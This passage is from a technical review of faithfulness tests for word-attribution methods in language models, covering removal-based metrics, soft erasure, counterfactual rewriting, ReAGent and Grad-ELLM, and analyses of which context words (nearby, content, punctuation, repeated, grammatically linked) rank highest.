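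comprehensiveness = average over l of [f(full text) − f(text without the l top-ranked words)]

sufficiency = average over l of [f(full text) − f(the l top-ranked words alone)]

Here f is the probability of the answer. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, although some later versions reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better. Hong and colleagues ran the same two tests on DePass with fixed cut-offs.

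Checking a ranking against the words people consider important can mislead, because a model may not use the text as a person would. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage and then blanked out the questions. The model gave the same answer as before in 64% of cases. A ranking that put the question's words near the bottom could be accurate for this model even if readers found it absurd.

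Removal tests have limits too. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that comprehensiveness was limited for every method it tested, because language models can produce plausible text from memory. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest possible scores on such tests depend on the model, so a method that scores 0.5 on one model and 0.4 on another may not have done better on the first.

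### Why a removal test favours removal scores

When a removal test deletes only one word, the drop in probability it measures is that word's leave-one-out score. Zhou and Shah point out that leave-one-out is therefore, by definition, the best possible method on a test that correlates each word's score with the effect of deleting it. Ju and colleagues argue more generally that a removal test is itself an attribution method, so using it to evaluate another method measures how similar the two are, not whether either is faithful.

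They showed this with three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier: leave-one-out by deletion, Kim and colleagues' averaging over BERT's substitutes, and HEDGE, which scores a group of words by replacing all the others with padding. Ju and colleagues then changed 20% of the words in each sentence in three ways. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Top words deleted | Top words replaced with BERT's guesses | Unimportant words replaced with padding |
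|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.896 |
| Averaging over substitutes | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.984 |

Each method scores best on the test that changes the text the same way the method does. The margin in the middle column is small, but the pattern confirms the suspicion that Kim and colleagues' own test favoured their method.

Leave-one-out has less of an advantage when the test removes many words. Zhou and Shah deleted words from a RoBERTa sentiment classifier's input both to compute leave-one-out scores and to test them, but leave-one-out still ranked only fifth.

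| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

LIME removes random groups of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. Shapley values also come from removing words in groups. These two methods ranked just behind direct search, and because they remove groups, they resemble the test more closely than leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time.

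Zhou and Shah respond to the circularity with direct search. They argue that if a metric defines a good ranking, researchers should search for the ranking that scores highest on it. Their program builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They found no strong evidence that the search succeeded by exploiting quirks of the classifier. But their argument only helps someone who already trusts the metric, and the shortened sentences are still out-of-distribution input.

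### Soft erasure

Another reply is to damage every word partially instead of removing some words completely. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes two tests that do this. If a word has a score of 0.8, the comprehensiveness test removes each entry of its input vector with a probability of 80%, while the sufficiency test keeps each entry with that probability. The tests therefore take the size of every score into account, and nobody has to choose how many top words to remove.

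To judge the tests themselves, they counted how often a real attribution method's scores did better than random scores on each test. Averaged over five methods and four classification tasks, the proportion rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

The gains are clear, but the levels are low. A test that could not distinguish real scores from random ones would reach 0.5 if there were no ties. Ties count as failures here, and they can occur because the formulas treat any rise in the answer's probability as no change. Soft erasure may have gained partly by producing fewer ties.

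### Rewriting the top words until the label flips

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) test attribution methods without using damaged text. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the words a method ranks highest so that the sentence stays fluent but the first model changes its answer. A ranking is better if the editor needs to rewrite fewer words to change the answer.

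The three editors were based on Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B. Each training example contained a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens masked, then its label, then the original text, so the editors learned to fill gaps in a way that fits a given label. The model under test was Gemma-2b, a small model from 2024, both fine-tuned for each task and in a general instruction-tuned version. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and sorting news into four topics (AG-News).

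For each text, an attribution method produces contrastive scores for the predicted label against the runner-up. The researchers mask the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, and the editor fills the gaps to suit the runner-up label. If Gemma's label does not change, they mask 20%, then 30%, up to 50%. If the label still has not changed at 50%, they stop and record the failure as 50%.

They also measured how unusual the altered texts were. They computed the improbability of 200 original sentences under Gemma and set a threshold that only the most improbable 1% exceeded. An altered text above the threshold counted as out-of-distribution. The table gives the percentages of out-of-distribution texts for SST-2 when they used leave-one-out scores (computed with zero vectors) to choose the words to change.

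| Change to the top-ranked words | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Rewritten by Pythia-2.8B | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Rewritten by GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| Deleted | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Hidden from attention | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Replaced with an unknown token | 1.8% | 97.3% |

For the instruction-tuned model, nearly every text with mask or unknown tokens was out-of-distribution. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still describes mask tokens as a way to hide a word without creating out-of-distribution artefacts. These rates suggest that researchers should check whether that is true for each model.

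Deletion also produces out-of-distribution text more often with some attribution methods than with others. On the same dataset and model, deleting the top-ranked words did so in 20% of cases with one gradient norm and 84% with input × gradient. Part of the difference in the methods' deletion-test scores may therefore come from this damage to the text.

The low rates for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign that fine-tuning makes a model resilient to altered text. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect odd text, so the threshold may be detecting less of it.

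All seven kinds of change led to similar rankings of the attribution methods with the fine-tuned model, but only the three editors gave similar rankings with the instruction-tuned model. This is a good reason to prefer rewriting for general-purpose models. The next table shows the average percentage of tokens masked, as a mean over the three editors. Lower percentages are better.

| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned | AG-News, instruction-tuned |
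|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Input × gradient | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random scores | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

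For the fine-tuned model, gradient norms did best on both sentiment datasets, with leave-one-out close behind. On AG-News, leave-one-out was best with two editors and second with the third. The instruction-tuned model was much harder to explain. No method beat random scores with all three editors on AG-News, and the gains elsewhere were small. On SST-2, masking by gradient norm let the editors flip 68% of the fine-tuned model's labels but only 33% of the instruction-tuned model's. Random masking let them flip 21% to 22%.

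This test rewards something close to the sensitivity that the gradient norm measures, even though the gradient norm doesn't estimate the effect of removing a word. An editor can flip the label of "The film is good" by changing "is" to "isn't", although the word "is" provides no evidence that the review is positive. Rewriting avoids damaging the text, but it probably favours methods that find words worth changing over methods that find the evidence in the original text.

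Integrated gradients may have done badly for a practical reason. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, well below the usual 20 to 300.

All three tasks are classification tasks. In open text, a rewritten context can make many different next words reasonable, so the results don't show which method works best for ordinary next-word prediction.

### ReAGent

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, developed a method for next-word prediction that needs only output probabilities. It starts with random scores for the context tokens and then repeats three steps:

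1. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with the guesses of RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words.
2. Run the language model and record how far the target's probability falls.
3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others if the probability fell, or do the reverse if it rose.

If the probability falls by 0.2, the update multiplies the replaced tokens' scores by 1.5, divides the others by 1.5, and rescales all the scores to sum to one. The program stops when it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and still find the target among the model's top three predictions. Zhao and Shan average three runs because the choice of tokens is random.

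ReAGent was compared with seven other methods on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Each short story in the LongRA dataset contains a known clue. For instance, a mention of Tennessee leads the model to predict "Nashville", with an irrelevant sentence between the clue and the prediction as a distraction. In TellMeWhy, the model explains why a character did something, and in WikiBio, it continues a biography.

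Zhao and Shan used soft erasure but replaced the drop in one label's probability with the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the whole next-word distribution moves:

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ_w (√P(w) − √Q(w))²)

This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common. It replaces the probability of a single token because that probability often fell almost to zero under any disturbance. The table shows comprehensiveness as the log of the ratio of each method's score to the score for random rankings, so zero means no better than random.

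| Method | LongRA | TellMeWhy | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| Input × gradient | 1.42 | 1.46 | 0.49 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 |
| Attention rollout | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Attention, all layers | −0.28 | 2.16 | 1.18 |

ReAGent also scored best on sufficiency for all three tasks. Across the averages by task and by model, it came first in 17 of 18 comparisons. The seven other methods did not include leave-one-out, so the results don't show whether replacing many tokens at once works better than removing them one at a time.

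The method's success may not be due to fluent replacements. When Zhao and Shan replaced words with random tokens instead of RoBERTa's guesses, comprehensiveness was higher on all six models, but the program needed roughly 9 to 35 times as many steps.

The clues in LongRA are known, so Zhao and Shan could use them to test the methods without relying on erasure. On the 354-million-parameter GPT-2, ReAGent's top words included the clue in 93% of stories, compared with 100% for Gradient SHAP and 99% for integrated gradients. Its top words avoided the distracting sentence in 71% of stories, compared with 93% for attention rollout. ReAGent did fairly well on both measures but led on neither, which is much less impressive than its scores in the erasure tests.

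### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in the soft tests. A word's score sets the chance that the test keeps it, so a method with higher scores on average keeps more text. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores, 18 with integrated gradients, and 8 with value zeroing, a removal method. Random scores therefore beat every established method on sufficiency, at 0.132 against 0.089 for integrated gradients.

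To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average a target π. Suppose method A gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and method B gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the words identically, but A keeps 1.5 words on average and B keeps 1.07. With π = 0.5, A's scores stay as they are (α = 1), and taking the square root of B's scores (α = ½) makes them equal to A's, so the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

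They also introduced Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. It multiplies each position's value vector by the gradient of the target's logit at the attention output, weights the result by how well the position's key matches the query, and sets negative totals to zero. The table gives averages over IMDB, SST-2, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), TellMeWhy and WikiBio, and higher is better in every column.

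| Method | Sufficiency, Llama 8B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 8B | Sufficiency, Mistral 7B | Comprehensiveness, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT (gradient-based) | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Plain gradients | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
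| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Every method beats random scores on sufficiency, but the removal, gradient and attention methods score nearly the same. Grad-ELLM leads on comprehensiveness, though its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ. It scored 2.40 there, meaning that removing the words it ranked highest moved the prediction more than twice as far as blanking the entire input. Over the other four datasets, value zeroing (0.568) and attention (0.567) have the highest averages, ahead of Grad-ELLM (0.550). Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses on these same metrics, separately for each dataset and model, but ran most of the other methods with default settings.

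ReAGent ranked first in Zhao and Shan's comparison, but in Huang and Chan's it did about as well as random scores on comprehensiveness. This was not a fair comparison, because Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 steps to save time, while Zhao and Shan's runs took between 108 and 364 steps on average, depending on the model.

On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, attention scored best on sufficiency and almost tied with Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness (0.416 against 0.420), so attention weights can still rank words usefully.

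Huang and Chan also ran the test with the attention weights frozen at their values for the full text, as in ΔLP. Value zeroing then scored best on comprehensiveness for the 8B Llama model, and Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine, so the best method may depend on whether the attention weights can change.

The corrected test makes the comparison fairer by equalising the amount of retained text, but it still replaces input vectors with zeros. Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may differ from natural text.

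### Tests on other recent models

Most recent comparisons still remove or blank out whole tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses zero vectors to test its method on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and other models, and *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top-ranked tokens with spaces. On a hate-speech dataset in *DMDIntel*, replacing the few toxic keywords that integrated gradients picked out greatly reduced accuracy, but the method overlooked less explicit words that also mattered. A method can therefore score well on comprehensiveness even if its list of important words is far from complete.

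Shilpika and colleagues compared their averaging method with leave-one-out, two gradient methods, LIME and ReAGent on six small models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. In most cases, their method did better than the others or came close. But they used only seven prompts, and they tested the rankings by replacing tokens, which is similar to how their method works.

For models that write out their reasoning, how a researcher combines scores may matter as much as the method that produces them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds graphs from the scores of five existing attribution methods. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the graphs did better than the same scores used directly in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average.

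## Which kinds of context words rank highest?

In the small model that Oh and Schuler tested, the top-ranked context word scored highest when it often occurs together with the word being predicted, as "wedding" does with "groom". Other researchers have removed or scrambled larger parts of the context and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. In most of their tests, nearby words mattered more than distant ones, and nouns and verbs mattered more than articles and prepositions. The second result depends partly on how they removed the words.

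### Oh and Schuler's regression

Oh and Schuler computed ΔLP, the version of the log-probability drop that doesn't require running the model twice, for the context words in the CoNLL-2012 development set. This text is annotated by hand for grammar and for which phrases refer to the same thing. To keep the analysis manageable, they used only the highest-scoring context word for each target, which left 162,882 word pairs. They then fitted a linear regression to predict each pair's score from its properties.

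The regression started with three baseline predictors: the number of words before the target, the distance between the two words, and the target's log probability. Oh and Schuler then added four more, one at a time, always choosing the one that improved the fit most:

- Bigram PMI measures how much more often the two words stand side by side in a large news collection than they would by chance. "Prime" and "minister" have a high value.
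- Document PMI does the same for words in the same document. "Wedding" and "groom" seldom stand side by side, but an article that contains one often contains the other.
- Syntactic dependency records whether a direct grammatical link joins the two words, as with "dog" and "barked" in "the dog barked".
- Coreference records whether the words belong to phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "Maria" and a later "she".

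To see how PMI works, suppose "wedding" occurs in 1% of documents and "groom" in 0.1%. By chance, 0.001% of documents would contain both. If 0.05% do, the pair occurs 50 times as often as chance predicts, and its PMI is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Unlike conditional PMI, this value doesn't depend on the rest of the context.

| Predictor, in order of entry | Gain in log likelihood on entry | Gain if entered first | Final coefficient |
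|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram PMI | 6,151 | 6,151 | 1.220 |
| Document PMI | 3,195 | 5,076 | 1.286 |
| Syntactic dependency | 1,982 | 3,860 | 1.055 |
| Coreference | 26 | 239 | 0.123 |

The log likelihood measures how well the regression fits the scores. Each coefficient is the number of bits by which ΔLP rises when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. Oh and Schuler conclude that language models rely mainly on which words tend to occur together, and less on grammar and coreference.

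The order of entry affects the gains because the predictors overlap. For example, an adjective and its noun are grammatically linked and often have a high PMI too, and the gain from this overlap is counted toward whichever predictor enters first. The gain for bigram PMI is 3.1 times that for dependency in the stepwise procedure, but only 1.6 times when each enters first. The four predictors rank in the same order both ways, so the order of entry exaggerates PMI's lead but doesn't fully explain it.

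Coreference may matter more for individual pairs than its tiny gain suggests. If only 1% of the pairs were coreferent, for example, the standard deviation of this yes-or-no predictor would be about 0.1. A coefficient of 0.123 would then mean that coreference adds about 1.2 bits to a pair's score. The overall gain would still be small because few pairs would be coreferent.

The gains also look large because there are so many data points. In a linear regression with n points, a gain of G in log likelihood removes this share of the variance that was left:

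1 − exp(−2G / n)

Bigram PMI accounts for 7.3% of the variation in the top scores, and all four predictors together account for 13%, so most of the variation comes from something else.

### What the top-ranked words were compared with

The regression includes only the top-ranked words. Its positive coefficient for dependency means that top-ranked words with a grammatical link to the target score higher than those without one. It doesn't show that linked words usually rank first, because testing that would require including the lower-ranked words.

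The same problem affects distance, which has a coefficient of 1.126. Oh and Schuler conclude that the model can use words far back in the text, and that these words contribute a lot when it does. Even so, distant words may rarely rank first. Suppose that for 90 out of 100 targets, the top word is the one right before the target, with a score of 3 bits, and that for the other 10 it is a word 200 positions back, with a score of 8 bits. Distance then has a positive effect on the top score, although the nearest word usually ranks first. Some effect of this kind is likely, because a distant word ranks first only if it outscores every nearby word.

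The ranking of PMI, dependency and coreference comes from this one regression, which used a 125-million-parameter model and English text. Oh and Schuler warn that the ranking may not hold for languages with freer word order. ΔLP also holds the attention weights fixed, so if a word helps the model find the right antecedent by redirecting attention, ΔLP would miss part of that word's effect.

### Distance

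The simplest way to test how much distant words matter is to cut off the earlier text, as Khandelwal and colleagues did with their LSTM in 2018. Perplexity came within 1% of its full-context value once the model had the last 150 tokens of a news text or the last 250 of a Wikipedia article. Predicting determiners such as "the" required only the last 10 tokens, while predictions of rare words benefited from more than 200.

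Transformers need only a short context for most of their predictions, though they can use much longer ones. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on news, stories, Wikipedia articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and books. They hid all but the last 32 tokens from the model's attention, then gradually uncovered more until the model ranked the true next token first, with a probability at least 20 percentage points above the second's. For 75–80% of the predictions, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even with up to 7,000 tokens available.

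The pattern was similar in Llama models of three sizes and in Wikipedia articles in eight languages. However, Vakilian and colleagues included only targets that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, which probably favours easy targets. The model needed more text when they required its whole next-word distribution to be close to the one it produced from the full text. Under their strictest threshold, many predictions needed nearly the full text.

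Distant text also improves predictions on average. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the average surprisal per character in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, it was still falling slowly at 10,000 characters of context, or roughly 2,000 tokens. On poems, it seemed to level off. Large improvements on a few tokens can lower the average. If distant text lowers the surprisal of one token in 100 by 2 bits and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by 0.02 bits per token.

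These experiments remove long stretches of text, so they don't show how single words rank. When Jiang and colleagues removed one word at a time from the reasoning of Qwen-3.5-4B, most words had little effect on the next-word distribution, but a few had a large effect, including some far from the target. Their published curves cover only two target words, which is enough to show that distant words can rank high but not how often they do.

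The best supported of these findings is that most predictions need only recent text. It holds for an LSTM and several transformers, whether researchers cut off the earlier text or hide it from attention. But an earlier word can still have a nonzero score when the recent text is enough, because it may still raise the target's probability.

### Content words and function words

In the LSTM tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, dropping all the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than five tokens back raised perplexity by 65%. Dropping all the function words (the rest, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns) over the same range raised it by only about 15%, similar to the effect of dropping the same share of words at random. Beyond 20 tokens, only content words had a sizeable effect.

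Some of this damage may come from out-of-distribution input. To avoid this problem, O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained a new model for each kind of altered text. All the models had GPT-2's architecture and learned from Wikipedia. One saw 512 extra tokens of earlier text intact, another saw none of them, and the others saw them in altered form. The share of useful information lost is

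(loss with altered text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the text − loss with intact text)

If the three losses, in order of first appearance, are 2.92, 2.90 and 3.00, the alteration removes 20% of the information. The table shows results for the first 256 tokens after the altered text and for the next 256.

| Change to the earlier text | Information lost, first 256 tokens | Information lost, next 256 tokens |
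|---|---|---|
| Only nouns kept | 20% | None |
| Only names and quantities kept | 39% | 31% |
| Sentences shuffled | 17% | 14% |
| Groups of three words shuffled | 31% | 50% |
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Replaced with the preceding 512 tokens | 55% | 69% |

Keeping nouns and verbs reduced the loss in the nearer range to 13%, while keeping only function words caused a much larger loss. In the farther range, the models did slightly better with nouns alone than with the full text. O'Connor and Andreas suspect the shorter text reduced overfitting. These percentages are shares of a small gain, since lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%.

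Word order in distant text also mattered more than in the older LSTM, where shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. The models differed in both training and architecture, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the change.

O'Connor and Andreas then altered the text only at test time, as Khandelwal and colleagues had done. Removing word classes now raised the loss considerably, including removals that had not raised it for the retrained models. Function words may therefore carry little information that a model needs, but a model trained on text that contains them still predicts badly when they are missing. A score based on deletion reflects both the lost information and the effect of unfamiliar input.

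The same caution applies to *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), which deleted common function words (stopwords), articles or punctuation from test questions. It tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong, which hides facts in long distracting texts. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models.

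| Text given to the model | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Without articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Without punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Without stopwords | 35.1% | 32.9% |

Removing stopwords clearly hurts the model's performance, but it also deletes many words, and Razzhigaev and colleagues did not delete an equal number of content words for comparison. Their results therefore don't show that a function word matters more than a noun.

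Dangal and Shakya (2026) did make such a comparison in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They replaced every function token (article, preposition or punctuation mark) within a certain distance of a target word with a newline character, and measured the change in the target's probability. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen content tokens. The table shows the number of tested distances at which replacing function tokens had the larger effect.

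| Model | Articles | Prepositions | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2 of 21 | 16 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Content tokens mattered more at most distances in every case except prepositions in OPT-1.3B. In that model, replacing the prepositions within 50 tokens of the target lowered its probability by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for content tokens. Within 5 tokens, the drop was 6.4 points for prepositions and 12.6 for content tokens. The design may explain part of the larger effect of prepositions in the wide window, because replacing every preposition always includes those closest to the target, while a random sample of content tokens often misses the closest ones. Repeated runs with the same settings also gave average effects that differed by up to a factor of two, so the exception needs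 confirmation.

The removal method matters for function words in particular. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) used grammar tests from BLiMP to compare deleting these words with blocking attention to and from them. Deletion hurt performance more, which the paper attributes to losing the positions the words had occupied.

Among content words, numbers can rank very high. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the top-ranked word in each school maths problem, the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-4B fell from 72.3% to 44.2%. When they suppressed a random candidate word instead, accuracy was 73.5%. They think the top word was often a number needed for the calculation. The words they found influential also include many connectives and pronouns, so word class alone doesn't reliably predict a single word's rank.

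Work on shortening prompts suggests the same. *DiffuMask* (2026) trains a model to remove unneeded tokens from prompts. In small samples from three datasets, the removed tokens had nearly the same mix of word classes as the original prompts. On one dataset, the method removed punctuation somewhat more often and verbs somewhat less often.

### Punctuation and first tokens

Punctuation ranked low in the comparison by Dangal and Shakya, where it had a larger effect than content tokens at only 1 of 62 distances. But *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that in prompts optimised by a program, the single most influential token was punctuation more often than any other type of token. Punctuation and nouns were also highly influential in ordinary prompts. Position may be part of the reason, since many prompts end in a full stop or question mark, right before the first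 predicted token.

Punctuation marks can also hold information about the words before them. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a system to reconstruct the preceding text from the model's vectors at a single token. It worked best from determiners and punctuation and worst from nouns. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), researchers set the vectors of selected tokens to zero. In GPT-2's later layers, performance stayed high when they kept only the full stops and question marks, and collapsed when they removed only those. In a DeepSeek model, these two results occurred together only in the first layer, and in a Gemma model they never occurred in the same layer.

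A punctuation mark's rank could depend on the method. Suppose a full stop's vector contains information from the earlier word "Paris". Setting that vector to zero in a late layer destroys the information, so the full stop appears important. ΔLP instead counts that information toward the importance of "Paris". Deleting the full stop from the input gives a result between these two, because the model may store the same information at another position.

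The first token of a text is often an attention sink. Where Dangal and Shakya's measurements happened to include it, average attention rose to 3.7 times the level five tokens back in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and to 2.6 times in OPT-1.3B. They did not remove the token, so these figures don't show whether removing it would greatly lower the next word's log-probability.

In another experiment, they raised the attention on function tokens by 16–24%, measured five tokens back, and found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, which is a reason for doubt. Attention is still relevant, since the words whose removal changed the top prediction in the tests by Jiang and colleagues received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention.

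### Repeated words

An earlier copy of the target word can be among the most important context words, at least when it is close. Khandelwal and colleagues removed earlier copies of each target from an LSTM's 300-token context of news text. When a copy was within the last 50 tokens, removing the copies raised perplexity by almost 9%, compared with only about 3.5% for removing everything beyond the last 50 tokens. When the only copies were farther back, removing them raised perplexity by 2%, compared with 12% for removing all the distant text. The LSTM seemed to copy nearby words directly but to use distant text only for its general subject.

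The choice of replacement affected the size of the probability drop here too. When Khandelwal and colleagues swapped a nearby copy of the target word for another word of the same class and similar frequency, perplexity rose by up to 14%. A wrong word apparently hurt the model's predictions more than a missing one.

Oh and Schuler found the same tendency with ΔLP in OPT-125M. When the main noun of a phrase had already appeared in the context, its earlier occurrence contributed substantially to the prediction. They connect this with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Two models with very different architectures, tested with different removal methods, therefore both copy nearby words, but both are small by current standards.

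Repetition may also explain some of the regression's results. Oh and Schuler did not include a predictor for whether the context word and the target were the same word. A rare word that appears once in a document is likely to appear there again, so some of the effect attributed to document PMI may come from the model copying the earlier word.

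## Are the highest-ranked words the relevant ones?

The highest-ranked words are often not the ones a reader would call relevant, partly because "important" can mean several things. A context word may have a large effect on the prediction, it may matter to the meaning of the text, or the model may name it when asked what the prediction depended on. The log-probability drop measures only the effect on the prediction.

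A word can strongly affect a model's answer even when it has no bearing on what the correct answer is. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The model misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the function computes.

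### Words linked by grammar

Oh and Schuler tested whether the words with the highest ΔLP are the ones that grammar links to the target. They used the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, which is annotated by hand for grammar, and treated the later word in each link as the target. If a target had links to n earlier words, they took the n earlier words in the sentence with the highest ΔLP and calculated precision, the share of them that were linked to the target. The baseline is the precision expected from picking n earlier words in the sentence at random.

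| Link | ΔLP | Random words | Average bigram PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun ("old dog") | 82.6% | 36.0% | 4.36 |
| Compound ("stock market") | 80.4% | 39.6% | 4.97 |
| Verb and direct object ("chased the cat") | 70.4% | 22.0% | 0.91 |
| Subject and verb ("dogs bark") | 61.2% | 39.8% | 1.38 |
| Noun and modifying noun ("end of the war") | 53.8% | 26.1% | −0.41 |
| Verb and other noun ("sat on the floor") | 52.5% | 24.3% | −0.68 |
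| Preposition and noun ("on the floor") | 52.4% | 28.0% | −0.29 |
| Determiner and noun ("the dog") | 52.0% | 36.5% | 1.51 |
| All links | 56.2% | 29.2% | 1.11 |

The two links with the highest precision also have by far the highest PMI. Oh and Schuler conclude that the apparent connection between the model's predictions and grammar may be an effect of collocation, the tendency of certain words to occur together.

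They point out one exception, the direct object, which has high precision despite a low PMI. This exception is bigger than it looks, because compared with random words, ΔLP gains 48 points on direct objects, more than on any other link in the table. Determiners also fit poorly, with a higher PMI than direct objects but the lowest precision. In the earlier regression, a grammatical link still raised ΔLP after controlling for both kinds of PMI, so collocation is only part of the explanation.

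Random words are also an easy baseline to beat for adjectives and compounds, because the linked word usually comes directly before the noun. Always picking the nearest word might do about as well as ranking words by change in probability. Nearness is less likely to explain the direct-object result, because a verb and its object often have an article or an adjective between them.

### Earlier mentions of the same thing

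Oh and Schuler ran a similar test on reference, using the CoNLL-2012 texts. For each phrase that refers to something already mentioned, they found the context word with the highest ΔLP for the whole phrase. They counted it as a success if the word belonged to an antecedent, an earlier phrase for the same person or thing. The baseline picks the most recent word with the same part of speech as the phrase's main word, such as the last pronoun before a pronoun.

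| Main word of the phrase | ΔLP | Baseline | Main word repeated from an antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronoun | 26.6% | 36.8% | 30.9% |
| Possessive pronoun | 23.3% | 36.5% | 30.6% |
| Name, singular | 61.2% | 23.2% | 68.8% |
| Name, plural | 70.7% | 57.3% | 68.0% |
| Common noun, singular | 43.4% | 12.6% | 48.8% |
| Common noun, plural | 47.0% | 24.7% | 55.0% |
| All phrases | 38.2% | 28.7% | 43.3% |

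ΔLP finds antecedents well when the text repeats the same name or noun, but it does worse than the simple baseline on pronouns. Oh and Schuler attribute the successes to verbatim repetition.

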